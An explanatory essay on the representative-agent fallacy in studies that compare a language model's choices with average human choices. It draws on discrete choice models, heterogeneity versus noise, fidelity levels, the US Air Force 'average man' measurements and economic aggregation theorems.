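# The representative-agent fallacy in comparing AI choices with average human behaviour

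## What is compared when an AI's choices match average human choices

Researchers often study the preferences of a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) by giving it the same choices they give people and comparing the answers. They usually average the human answers over a sample. The representative-agent fallacy is concluding that the model has human preferences just because its answers come close to that average. This treats a varied population as one person, and the model as a copy of that person.

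"Representative agent" is the economists' term for a single imagined chooser whose choices stand for those of a whole group. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, describe an agent who inherits the structure of the preferences of the population she represents. "Representative-agent fallacy" is only a description, not an established name, and economists have criticised the error under other headings. *A Fallacy of Composition*, a paper on macroeconomics, faults the representative-agent framework for blurring statements that hold for individuals with statements that hold for the aggregate. Its example is the general price level, which resists falling more than it resists rising. Many economists took this as a sign that individual firms must behave in the same lopsided way, which does not follow. (Logicians would call a step from the whole to its parts a fallacy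 of division; composition runs the other way.)

### Choice experiments, shares and trade-offs

In a choice experiment, a researcher asks people to choose between options that differ in a few attributes, and varies those attributes from question to question. *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation*, a study from Sichuan, China, used attributes such as the hospital's tier, the pharmacist's professional title and the cost of the service. The researcher infers how much people value a senior pharmacist from the options they choose and reject, so they don't have to state it themselves.

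The simplest summary of the answers is the choice share, the fraction of a group that picks a given option in a question. For a model, the group is a set of runs. The researcher asks the question many times, perhaps describing a different person in each prompt, and counts how often the model picks each option.

A trade-off is the rate at which a chooser gives up one attribute for another, such as euros for an hour less of travel. To estimate it, the researcher assumes that an option's value to the chooser, its utility, is a weighted sum of its attributes. She estimates the weights from the choices and divides one by another. In a worked example on train travel in the software documentation at R-universe, the estimates are 26 euros to save an hour of travel, 5 euros to avoid a change of trains and 14 euros for a more comfortable class. With illustrative weights of −1.3 for an hour of travel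 and −0.05 for a euro, the first trade-off is 1.3 / 0.05 = 26 euros per hour.

Getting from weights to shares requires a model of chance, since people with equal weights do not always choose alike. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard textbook, splits utility into a part that the researcher observes and a part that she does not. Let V be the observed utility of option A minus that of option B, and let ε be the unobserved part of the difference. The chooser picks A when V + ε is above zero, which is to say when ε is above −V. If ε follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative form is F(ε) = 1 / (1 + e^−ε), the probability of choosing A is

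P(A) = 1 − F(−V) = e^V / (1 + e^V).

This is the logit model for two options. If a fast train saves an hour and costs 20 euros more than the slow one, the weights above give V = 1.3 − 20 × 0.05 = 0.3 and P = 57%. At a surcharge of 26 euros, V is zero and P is 50%. At 40 euros, the fast train's share drops to 33%.

Doubling both weights leaves the trade-off at 26 euros an hour but changes the shares at 20 and 40 euros to 65% and 20%. As Train notes, utility has no natural scale, and the shares reflect only the size of the weights relative to the unobserved part of utility. Random answering also leaves trade-offs unchanged. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Americans made between life stories. It points out that if 20% of respondents chose at random, the estimated coefficients would shrink by 20%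 but their ratios would not change. A model can therefore match human trade-offs without matching human shares, so a report that one matches should not be read as a report that the other does.

According to *Do farmers value rice varieties tolerant to droughts and floods?*, a choice experiment from Odisha in India, the unobserved part covers both differences in taste that the researcher has not observed and people's errors in perceiving and weighing the options. A share of 57% could therefore come from a hundred identical people who each take the fast train 57% of the time, or from 57 people who would always take it and 43 who never would. Variation in one chooser's answers to a repeated question is response noise, and lasting differences between people are heterogeneity. Asking each person one question once cannot separate the two.

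### One person's weights and the weights of a sample

"Human weights" can mean three things. Each person has their own weights, which a researcher can estimate well only from many of that person's answers. Across a population, these weights form a distribution with a mean, a spread and correlations (people who care a lot about time may also care a lot about comfort). The pooled set is the single set of weights that best reproduces everybody's answers taken together.

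*What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, based on a 2017 online survey in the UK, shows the difference in practice. Its analysts first fitted a conditional logit, a choice model that assumes all respondents share one set of preferences. They then fitted a mixed logit, in which each person has their own trade-offs, drawn from an estimated distribution. For an attribute whose weight varies across respondents, a mixed logit gives both the average weight and the standard deviation. The analysts made the mixed logit their main result, then looked for subgroups of respondents with similar preferences.

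Comparisons with LLMs tend to use a single set of preference estimates. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) gave models travel dilemmas, fitted multinomial logits (the logit for more than two options) to their choices, and compared the implied willingness to pay with human benchmark values from the economics literature. The models' values were generally higher. The paper uses the human figures to give a sense of size and direction, not as the correct answer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate preferences for "a representative member" of the population, and they state that reproducing the distribution of human responses is not their test. That is a legitimate target, but a close match would look the same whether or not Americans agree with one another.

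### Three levels of fidelity

In much of the related work, the researcher gives the model a persona, which is a description of a particular person, and the model predicts that person's answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) defines three levels at which such predictions can be faithful. It calls a question an item and the average human answer to it the item mean.

Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each question to equal the average human answer, called the item mean. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions for each question to have the same spread and shape as the human answers. Individual fidelity also requires each person's predicted deviation from the item mean to match their actual deviation.

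The table gives invented answers from three people to two questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The middle columns shuffle perfect predictions among the three people, so Ines gets Paul's, Paul gets Ravi's and Ravi gets Ines's. The last two columns give everyone the mean answer to each question.

| | Own answer, Q1 | Own answer, Q2 | Shuffled prediction, Q1 | Shuffled prediction, Q2 | Item mean for all, Q1 | Item mean for all, Q2 |
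|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Paul | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ravi | 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Range | 2 to 8 | 3 to 9 | 2 to 8 | 3 to 9 | none | none |

The shuffled predictions have the right mean and spread on both questions but are wrong for every person on every question. Ines is 3 points below the mean on the first question and 3 above it on the second, but her shuffled predictions are at the mean on the first and 3 points below it on the second. Predicting the item mean for everyone preserves only item-mean fidelity, yet its average error is 2 points, compared with 4 for the shuffled predictions. A low average error is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell people apart.

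When a question has only two options, the average answer determines the whole distribution of answers. If A is coded as 1 and B as 0, the mean is the share of people who chose A, so a mean of 0.7 can only come from 70% choosing A and 30% choosing B. A model that matches this share, and whose own answers are also plain choices, therefore matches the distribution for that question. Matching the share on each question doesn't establish whether the model reproduces which choices go together in the same person.

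*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compared LLM and human choices using a conjoint experiment, a choice experiment in which profiles vary in several attributes at once. LLMs reproduced human choices fairly accurately when the analysis took one attribute at a time, but they did not consistently reproduce the joint distribution of the chosen profiles or the choices of individuals. The paper explains that a model can get the average preference for highly skilled profiles right and still miss how people trade off skill against country of origin.

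Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use LLM predictions in place of human answers. By their criteria, 35 tested only whether the predictions matched the average human answer to each question (item-mean fidelity), and 11 tested whether they matched the distribution of human answers (distributional fidelity). Only 6 compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

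### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning from a match to "human preferences" goes as follows, with w standing for a set of trade-offs.

1. Over a set of questions, the model picks each option about as often as the human sample does.
2. A chooser with trade-offs w would pick the options that often.
3. So the model has trade-offs w.
4. w is the human average.
5. So the model has the preferences that people have.

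*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* estimates trade-offs from the model's choices and compares them with human values. Studies that do this start at step 3 of the argument.

Step 1 is a measurement, so the usual concerns apply: how close the match is, how many questions it covers, and whether it would hold on new questions. Step 2 is a claim about a fitted model, and the researcher can check the fit, but the other three steps are harder to check.

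Step 3 infers what *did* produce the shares from what *would* produce them. That inference is justified only if nothing else could have produced them. Another set of weights might have, especially if there are few questions and they are similar. So might a mixture of choosers, none of whom has w, or a rule that picks options without trading off attributes. How seriously to take these alternatives depends on the design of the experiment.

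The doubt about step 4 is over what "average" means. The word may refer to the pooled set of weights, the mean of people's own weights, or the mean of their trade-offs. These can differ because a trade-off is a ratio, and the ratio of two means does not generally equal the mean of the ratios.

Step 5 draws a conclusion about individual people from the average. This does little harm if nearly everyone has trade-offs close to w, but if people differ widely, w may describe nobody. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*, warn that a group's aggregated preferences may bear little or no similarity to those of any member, whatever the method of aggregation. People who all satisfy one theory of choice can even behave collectively as if they satisfied a competing one. Replications and larger samples do not remove this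 artefact, because it is present in the population itself and so recurs each time.

A researcher can stop before step 5 and still learn something. At a minimum, the "revelation conjecture" of Abdel Haq and colleagues requires only that the estimate from the model's choices carry statistical information about the estimate from human choices, which could be true even if no two people in the population agree.

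### Two neighbouring errors

The ecological fallacy also involves an inference from groups to individuals. In its best-known form, it mistakes a correlation between group averages for a correlation between people. For example, richer people may not choose the fast train more often than poorer people do, even if more travellers choose it in towns with higher average incomes. The richer towns may lie further out, so that everyone there is in a hurry. This mistake requires several groups and two variables, and its conclusion is about people, whereas the representative-agent fallacy requires only one group and its conclusion is about the model, which is outside the group but supposedly shares what its members have. Some writers use "ecological fallacy" for any inference from a group to its members, and in that sense step 5 contains one.

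The other error is to infer preferences from behaviour when people make mistakes. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that life is priceless but does not fasten the seatbelt. Inattention and weak self-control make people's choices differ from what they want, and a model that has learned to choose as people do may have learned their mistakes too. The economists say they cannot yet be certain whether LLMs recover preferences or copy "systematic biases that masquerade as preferences". This problem can arise with only one person, since a model could reproduce every choice of a careless driver and still be wrong about what she values. The representative-agent fallacy is a separate problem, which can arise even if nobody makes mistakes, as long as people want different things.

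## How average trade-offs can reproduce choice shares and fit no one

Step 1 of the inference holds if an AI model's choice shares match a human sample's exactly, but the later steps can still fail. Step 3 infers a set of trade-offs from the shares, step 4 equates those trade-offs with the human average, and step 5 draws conclusions about people from that average. A population simple enough to check by hand can provide a counterexample to each of these three steps.

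### A compromise that nobody would choose

Suppose people care about longevity and income, and a researcher scores both from 0 to 1. Half the people give longevity a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody answers at random. Option A offers 1 on longevity and 0 on income, B offers 0 and 1, and C offers 0.6 on both.

| Chooser | Value of A (1, 0) | Value of B (0, 1) | Value of C (0.6, 0.6) | Picks |
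|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity half | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | A |
| Income half | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B |
| Average weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |

When only A and B are on offer, the group splits 50:50. A chooser with the average weights is indifferent between them, and if she tosses a coin, her choice shares match the group's. An LLM with those weights that picked A in half its runs would match too. But once the researcher adds C, the average chooser picks it every time, although no person ever does. The weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are the human averages, so step 4 is sound here. Step 5 fails because no person has those weights.

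The more people disagree, the worse the average chooser predicts their choices. An option that scores c on both attributes is worth c to everybody. The average chooser takes it when c is above 0.5, but the people take it only when c is above 0.9. If their weights were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, they would take it once c passed 0.6, and the average chooser would be wrong about far fewer options.

Every person in the population ranks C second, but the average weights rank it first, and someone who read the three-way shares of 50%, 50% and 0% as one person's preferences would rank it last. With two options, a single cut-off in the share can separate the two possible rankings, but *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) shows that with three or more, different rankings can generally lead to the same choice probabilities.

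Asking about pairs does not help if the researcher then pools the answers. A against B splits 50:50, and so do A against C and B against C, since half the people prefer C to whichever extreme they dislike. A logit fitted to all three pairs gives both attributes a weight of zero. It describes someone who cares about neither longevity nor income, in a population where everybody cares strongly about one of them. (The average chooser does at least respect unanimity between two options. If everyone's weighted sum favours one option, so does the average of those sums, although the economist Alan Kirman found that representative agents in markets can lack even this property.)

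Something similar can happen when developers train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a model using pairs of responses that people have compared, as if everyone scored responses with the same reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. All three score a medium-length summary 1. The first type scores a long summary 4 and a short one 0, the second scores short 4 and long 0, and the third scores both 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones 1, yet DPO favours medium because it ranks responses by how often a random reader prefers them to a random alternative. Readers prefer the medium summary to each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

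In this case, pooling the choices produced the compromise and averaging the rewards would have avoided it, whereas in the longevity example the average weights caused the problem. Shirali and colleagues also used a survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Pooled comparisons ranked the third of the four answers first, although each of the three political groups ranked it only second or third. The researchers had to assume a choice model to estimate each group's rewards, so the example uses real survey percentages to illustrate the problem but does not test a trained model.

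### One noisy chooser or many certain ones

The second population consists of people who each have a highest price that they would pay for an extra year of life. They accept every offer up to that price and refuse every offer above it, without error. Their highest prices follow a logistic distribution with its centre at $10,000 and a scale of $3,000. (About 3% of them then have a price below zero, which does no harm to the argument.) The share who accept at price p is the share whose highest price is at least p:

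S(p) = 1 / (1 + e^((p − 10,000) / 3,000)).

This gives 73% at $7,000, 50% at $10,000 and 27% at $13,000.

The same shares could come from one person who values the year at $10,000 but makes an error each time she judges an offer. Her errors are independent and logistic, with a scale of $3,000. She accepts at price p when 10,000 + ε is at least p, where ε is her error, and this again has probability S(p). Because the two formulas are identical at every price, a larger sample or a finer grid of prices won't distinguish her from the population. This breaks step 3, because we can't tell from the shares whether they came from thousands of people with different trade-offs or one chooser with a trade-off of $10,000 per year. An LLM's pooled answers under many personas could likewise come from either kind of source.

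Pairs of answers from the same respondent do distinguish them. The table shows what happens when the researcher offers each respondent the year at $7,000 and again at $13,000.

| Answers | Varied population, no noise | One noisy chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 27% | 20% |
| Accepts only at $7,000 | 46% | 53% |
| Refuses both | 27% | 20% |
| Accepts only at $13,000 | 0% | 7% |

Nobody in the varied population accepts the $13,000 offer and refuses the $7,000 one, because anyone willing to pay $13,000 is also willing to pay $7,000. The noisy chooser does this in about 7% of pairs (0.27 × 0.27). In each column, total acceptance is still 73% at the lower price and 27% at the higher.

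The logistic shape isn't essential, because any distribution of highest prices across people could also be the distribution of one person's errors. In real populations, people's tastes differ and their choices are noisy. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, study choices between a lottery and a sure payment. They prove that if tastes and noise are symmetrically distributed and independent of each other, a varied population can produce exactly the same patterns of choice shares as one noisy chooser with the population's mean preference. When both distributions are normal, their variances add. For example, if people's values have a standard deviation of $3,000 and each person's noise has a standard deviation of $4,000, they produce the same shares as a single chooser whose noise has a standard deviation of $5,000.

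O'Donoghue and colleagues tested whether people have stable preferences that show up both in their choices and in the values they state for a lottery. The aggregate shares were statistically inconsistent with stable preferences in only 12% of 424 experiments that had collected both from the same people, even under the strictest assumptions about those shares. But when the researchers linked each person's choice to that person's stated value, and assumed normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments from the same source. Some of those rejections may be due to the assumption of normality rather than to unstable preferences, but either would have been hard to detect from the aggregate shares alone.

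A formula from Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, expresses the test with paired answers as a measure of lasting disagreement. Code one answer as +1 and the other as −1. Let μ be the average answer over the whole group, and let τ be the variance, from person to person, of each person's own long-run average answer. Anonymous answers determine μ and nothing else. At $7,000, where 73% accept, μ is 0.46, and τ could be anything from 0 to 1 − μ², which is 0.79. Repeating the question to the same people pins it down:

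τ / 2 = (how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with herself).

At $10,000, two different people from the varied population make different choices half the time, but each person always repeats her own choice, so τ is 1. The noisy chooser's repeated choices differ from each other as often as two different people's choices do, so τ is 0.

A third possible source of a 50:50 split is people who have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting respondents decline to choose can reveal how many such people there are, but repeating the question cannot. They checked their results only on simulated data, and the formula assumes that only a person's stable taste links her two answers. Real respondents may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like stable preferences.

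*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* fits a logit with one set of weights because it studies one model setting, not a population of decision-makers. It notes that this approach is compatible with a temperature of zero, which reduces the variability of a model's output, because the logit's random term then stands for unobserved differences between dilemmas. A model that always gives the same answer to the same dilemma could therefore have much the same fitted curve as a human sample whose members disagree.

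### When the fitted weight is not the average weight

In the price example, the noisy chooser at least had the population's average trade-off. Step 4 also fails for the third population, because the weight that best fits its choices is not its average weight.

Let option A have x more of some attribute than option B, and let the two be alike otherwise. Person i gives the attribute a weight b_i, which varies from person to person as a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation σ. Each answer also includes noise e, which is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the weight. This is a probit, the counterpart of the logit with normal rather than logistic noise. Person i picks A when

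b_i·x + e > 0.

To get the population's share, write b_i as β + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. The condition becomes

βx + (σxz + e) > 0.

The part in brackets is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with variance σ²x² + 1. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

P(A) = Φ( βx / √(1 + σ²x²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

If β = 1 and σ = 2, the share at x = 1 is Φ(1/√5), or 67%. A researcher who has asked only about x = 1 and assumes a single chooser with the same noise would infer a weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45. At other values of x, that chooser's share would be Φ(0.45x).

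| Difference x | Population | Single chooser fitted at x = 1 | Single chooser with the mean weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 59% | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 69% | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 69% | 91% | 99.9% |

The fitted chooser's probability is right at x = 1 but 22 points too high at x = 3. The probability for a person with the average weight is too high in every row, even where the researcher collected the data. These errors arise because averaging people's choice probabilities does not give the choice probability of the average person. Shirali and colleagues find that DPO misses the average reward because it substitutes one for the other in the same way, and note that this is a poor approximation when preferences vary a lot.

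The population's share choosing A stops rising because some people dislike the attribute. As x grows, noise matters less, and people choose according to the sign of their weight. With these numbers, 69% have a positive weight, so A's share never exceeds about 69%, however large x becomes. By contrast, a single chooser with constant noise and a positive weight picks A with a probability that approaches 100% as x grows.

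Unlike in the price example, the shares at different values of x contain some evidence of disagreement. The varied highest prices shifted each person's decision by an amount that didn't depend on the offer, whereas varied weights matter more as x grows. A researcher who trusts the probit form could recover both β and σ from the shares at x = 1 and x = 3, but only by assuming that noise is the same for every question. One person with a weight of 1 would produce the population's column exactly if her noise had a standard deviation of √(1 + 4x²), perhaps because she finds large differences harder to judge. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), the difficulty of comparisons cannot be uniquely identified from two-option choices over a finite set without further assumptions.

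### Why the average of the ratios is not the ratio of the averages

Step 4 has a further difficulty when researchers report trade-offs rather than weights. Two train travellers might both give an hour saved a weight of 1.3, while one gives a euro a weight of 0.025 and the other a weight of 0.075. The first would pay 52 euros to save an hour and the second about 17, so their mean willingness to pay is about 35 euros. Dividing their mean weight for an hour, 1.3, by their mean weight for a euro, 0.05, gives 26 euros instead.

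At a surcharge of 26 euros, the logit model predicts that the two travellers will take the fast train half the time on average. The 35 euros is the average amount they would pay. It is higher because dividing by a small weight gives a very large trade-off, so a traveller who hardly minds spending money raises the mean by more than a thrifty traveller lowers it. If the weight on a euro is normally distributed, it can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the mean trade-off has no finite value.

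In the longevity example, half the people value a unit of longevity at 9 units of income and half at one ninth of a unit. Averaging their trade-offs gives the absurd result that each good is worth 4.56 units of the other. The mean weights give a trade-off of 1 in both directions. A study that computes a model's trade-off from a single set of weights and compares it with a published human mean may therefore find a gap or a match only because it has compared two different kinds of average.

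### How rare the average person is

Even if most people are near the mean on each of ten attributes, there may be nobody who is near the mean on all ten. It is easier to imagine a population that includes such people when there are only two attributes.

Suppose each person's preferences have ten independent parameters that are normally distributed across the population. A person's squared distance from the average is the sum of their squared differences from the mean on each parameter, measured in standard deviations. Someone who differs by about a third of a standard deviation on every parameter has a squared distance of 1. The average squared distance is 10. Squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, so only 0.017% of people, fewer than 2 in 10,000, are within a squared distance of 1. The figure is 68% for one parameter, 39% for two, 20% for three and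 4% for five. Almost no one would have preferences close to those of a model that matched the human mean on all ten parameters. Step 5 therefore fails again, and it can fail without anyone holding extreme views.

The best-known physical case comes from the US Air Force, which measured more than 4,000 of its flying personnel in 1950. *Anthropometry Of Flying Personnel* (Hertzberg, Churchill and Daniels, 1954) reports the full survey, with 132 measurements. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) used the records of 4,063 men to see how many were average on ten measurements at once. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, with limits rounded to suit data in whole centimetres. Between 24% and 42% of the men qualified, depending on the measurement. Daniels then applied the ten measurements one after another.

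| Measurement | Men average on it alone | Men average on it and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 |
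| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 |

Even the two men who remained after nine rounds were not average in every measurement. Daniels checked 100 more measurements for one of them, and only 62 fell in the middle 40% of the group.

Bodily measurements are correlated. Tall men tend to have long sleeves, for example. This makes men who are average on every measurement more common than they would otherwise be. The counts in the middle column imply that, if the measurements were independent, about 6 men would have been left after five rounds and probably none after nine. The actual numbers were 28 and 2. Preferences may be correlated too, in which case the 0.017% is too low for them, but the Air Force data show that people who are average in every respect can be rare even when traits are correlated.

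Later accounts have embellished the study. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) links it to a redesign of cockpits and says that it left out the tallest and shortest 5% of the men. The original used the full sample and ten measurements useful for designing clothes. It says only that measurements for cockpits would have given much the same result.

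Their own repetition of the exercise is valuable all the same. They widened the band to 0.35 standard deviations and found 3 average people among 6,068 members of the US military, and none among 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe. All three were men, and pooling the sexes had eliminated the women sooner. Zero is therefore a fact about one sample and one set of limits, and the finding that holds up is that such people are extremely rare. (At 3 in 6,068 there would be about 4 million among the 7.9 billion people alive at the time. Pettys-Baker and colleagues print 387.1 million, about a hundred times too many.)

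Psychologists have found the same gap in theories of choice. Cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of decisions under risk, has five parameters. Popular summaries rely on their median values, such as a loss aversion of 2.25, which is often described as losses mattering twice as much as gains. In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang constructed seven imaginary people whose medians on all five parameters match the published ones. Their loss aversion ranges from 0.001 to 9.95, and each of them contradicts at least one of the theory's well-known features. Even the one whose loss aversion is exactly 2.25 underweights every probability of a loss. The seven are deliberately extreme inventions, so they show only that people this different could produce the published medians.

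In ten choice problems from an actual experiment, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum had reviewed, most people made the choice his model predicted, with majorities of 57% to 94%. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that if the ten choices were independent, only about 2% of people would side with the majority every time. Without assuming independence, that share could be anywhere from zero to 57%.

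Still, being far from the mean in ten parameters need not matter. Some parameters may hardly affect any choice people face, and two people with different weights will often pick the same option when it is much better. Distance from the average is a reason to doubt that a model's preferences match any person's, but how often this leads to different choices depends on the questions.

### What choice shares can identify

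Under some assumptions, choice shares from a large enough sample establish an average. In the price example, both explanations put the centre at $10,000, and we can find it by looking for the price that half the respondents accept. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this works whenever tastes and noise are symmetric and independent of each other. Without such assumptions, a narrow majority that mildly prefers A looks the same as one that strongly prefers it. Shirali and colleagues prove that we then can't even tell from anonymous choices which option has the higher average reward.

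Shares can also rule out a single chooser of a given kind. Suppose one person ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two thirds of them prefer X to Y, and two thirds prefer Y to Z. A single logit chooser with those shares would favor X over Y and Y over Z by 2 to 1, and therefore X over Z by 4 to 1, choosing X 80% of the time. In this group only one person in three prefers X to Z, so no single logit chooser fits all three shares. But when a single chooser does fit every share, as in the price example, that does not show that such a chooser exists.

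Choice shares only set limits on how many people make a particular combination of choices. Acceptance rates of 73% at $7,000 and 27% at $13,000 are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 27% of respondents accepting the $13,000 offer while refusing the $7,000 one. The noiseless population (0%) and the noisy chooser (7%) both fall inside that range. The limits are often wide. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the published percentages for the four parts of prospect theory's "fourfold pattern" of attitudes to risk are consistent with anywhere from 33% to 78% of people showing the whole pattern.

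Narrowing them requires several answers from each respondent, linked to that respondent. Shirali and colleagues use just two comparisons per person to estimate how much rewards vary between people. With data from three choice occasions, *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) can also recover how people of each type randomise, under its model of types. Mixed logits use linked answers to estimate the whole distribution of weights. Similarly, to find out whether an LLM's 50:50 split comes from indifference or from personas that disagree, a researcher has to ask each persona the question more than once.

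## When a group may be treated as a single chooser

Choice shares alone cannot establish that they came from a single chooser, but groups do sometimes behave as one person would, and economists have worked out when. The conditions depend on whether the single chooser has to match the group's total purchases, its average utility, its reaction to a change, or its members' views about which situation is better.

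### Gorman's condition

The economist William Gorman gave an answer for purchases in 1953, which Jackson and Yariv summarise. Let D_i(p, y_i) be what person i buys at prices p with an income of y_i. A representative demand D exists if

D(p, Σ y_i) = Σ D_i(p, y_i)

for every way of dividing the total income. This requires each person's purchases to rise with income in a straight line, and all the lines to have the same slope. The lines can start at different heights, so tastes may differ, but an extra euro must have the same effect whoever receives it.

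Suppose Ana spends 20 euros plus 30% of her income on food each week, and Ben spends 50 euros plus 30% of his. With weekly incomes of 300 euros each, they spend 110 and 140 euros, or 250 together. If 100 euros of income moves from Ana to Ben, they spend 80 and 170 euros, which is still 250. A single person who had their joint income and spent 70 euros plus 30% of it on food would also spend 250 euros.

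Suppose Ana spends 10% of her income on food and Ben spends 50%. With 300 euros each, they spend 180 euros on food together. If Ana transfers 100 euros to Ben, they spend 220. Their total income is 600 euros both times, so no rule based only on the total can produce both figures. The same problem can arise when their tastes are identical. If both spend nothing on restaurants out of their first 300 euros and half of everything above that, the same transfer raises their joint restaurant spending from zero to 50 euros.

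Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions that the requirement can also be met when people spend in different proportions, as long as each person's share of total income never changes. If Ana and Ben always have half the income each, and Ana spends 10% of hers while Ben spends 50% of his, a single person who spends 30% matches them at every level of total income. Kirman thinks that few economists would find either set of assumptions plausible. In a choice experiment, the mix of respondents corresponds to the income distribution, so a model that matches one sample has been shown to match only that mix.

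### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Most models with a representative agent do not start from purchases. The economist writes down one person's utility function and hopes that it can stand for a population of people with functions of the same kind. Jackson and Yariv ask when such a person exists. Let V(x; a) be the utility that a person of type a gets from an amount x, where a might measure her patience or her dislike of risk. A representative of type ā must satisfy

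Σ λ_i V(x_i; a_i) = V(Σ λ_i x_i; ā),

so that her utility from the average amount equals the group's average utility. The weights λ_i add up to 1, and no single person has all the weight. V must vary continuously with x, and the equation must hold for every possible allocation. Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative then exists only if

V(x; a) = c·x + h(a).

An extra unit must always be worth the same amount, c, to everyone, and a person's type can only add a constant.

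The proof is easiest to follow with two people of equal weight, Ana and Ben. The right-hand side depends only on their total, so moving one unit from Ben to Ana leaves it unchanged. Ana's gain in utility must therefore equal Ben's loss, however much each had before, so a unit must be worth the same to both of them at every level. Most utility functions in economics don't meet this condition because they make each extra unit worth less than the last. If utility is √x, holdings of 0 and 4 give an average utility of 1, while holdings of 2 and 2 give about 1.41, although the average holding is 2 in both cases.

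Respondents in a choice experiment all judge the same options, and for that situation there is a second theorem. It assumes that a runs from 0 to 1, that V is also continuous in a, and that there is at least one option whose utility always rises, or always falls, as a increases. A representative must exist for every combination of types. This is possible only if

V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x).

We can see why by labelling each type with the utility it gets from that one option. The representative's label must then be the average of the group's labels, and her utility from any other option must be the average of their utilities. Only a straight line has this property, so utility must be linear in the label.

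The usual measure of risk aversion does not fit this form. Jackson and Yariv consider people whose relative risk aversion is the same at every stake. If two such people have coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, their average utility has a coefficient of 0.5 at a reward of 1, 0.24 at 100 and 0.20 at 10,000, so no single chooser with a constant coefficient can represent them.

Differences in patience cause similar trouble, as the two economists had shown in earlier work. Suppose that one person values next year's money at 90% of this year's and another at 50%, with the same discount for every further year. On average they value money at 70% after one year and 53% after two. Their average utility is therefore higher from 100 euros now than from 136 euros in a year, but when both payments are a year further away, it is higher from the 136 euros. A researcher who treated these averages as one person's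 preferences would conclude that the person changes their mind as the payments get closer, although neither of the two people would.

The weighted sums that researchers fit to choice experiments do have the required form. If someone gives longevity a weight of w and income a weight of 1 − w, they value an option at w(longevity − income) + income, which is linear in w. Jackson and Yariv prove that when utility is linear in the parameter, a person with the average parameter has exactly the group's average utility. So the average chooser who picked the compromise option that nobody else wanted was a true representative in their sense.

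Whether a representative exists also depends on which family of utility functions is allowed. An average of concave functions is concave, so people with concave utility who judge the same options always have a representative with concave utility, though the representative's function may look quite unlike any of theirs.

### Kirman's four objections

Kirman criticised the macroeconomic practice of treating all consumers as one. His first objection was that a group of people who each maximise utility need not act like a utility maximiser. Results by Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel imply that only three properties of individual demand are sure to carry over to the group: demand varies continuously with prices, spending matches income, and only relative prices matter. Consistent choice may not carry over, so a group can choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is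 available. Kirman and Koch showed that this can happen even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

Group behaviour can also be regular when individual behaviour is not. Kirman reports a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which market demand is well behaved because preferences are very spread out. The result requires individuals only to stay within their budgets. A model that reproduces a regular aggregate pattern may therefore have learned a regularity that isn't in any one person's choices.

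Kirman's second objection is that a representative who matches the group today may react differently from the group when something changes. In the example where Ana spends 10% of her income on food and Ben spends 50%, the representative spends 30% of their joint income on food. If a tax takes 100 euros from Ben alone, the representative cuts her food spending by 30 euros, while the real cut is 50. Kirman cites a study by Kupiec and Sharpe in which new margin requirements, which limit how much investors may borrow to buy shares, affect only some investors, so the representative constructed before the rule no longer matches the market after it.

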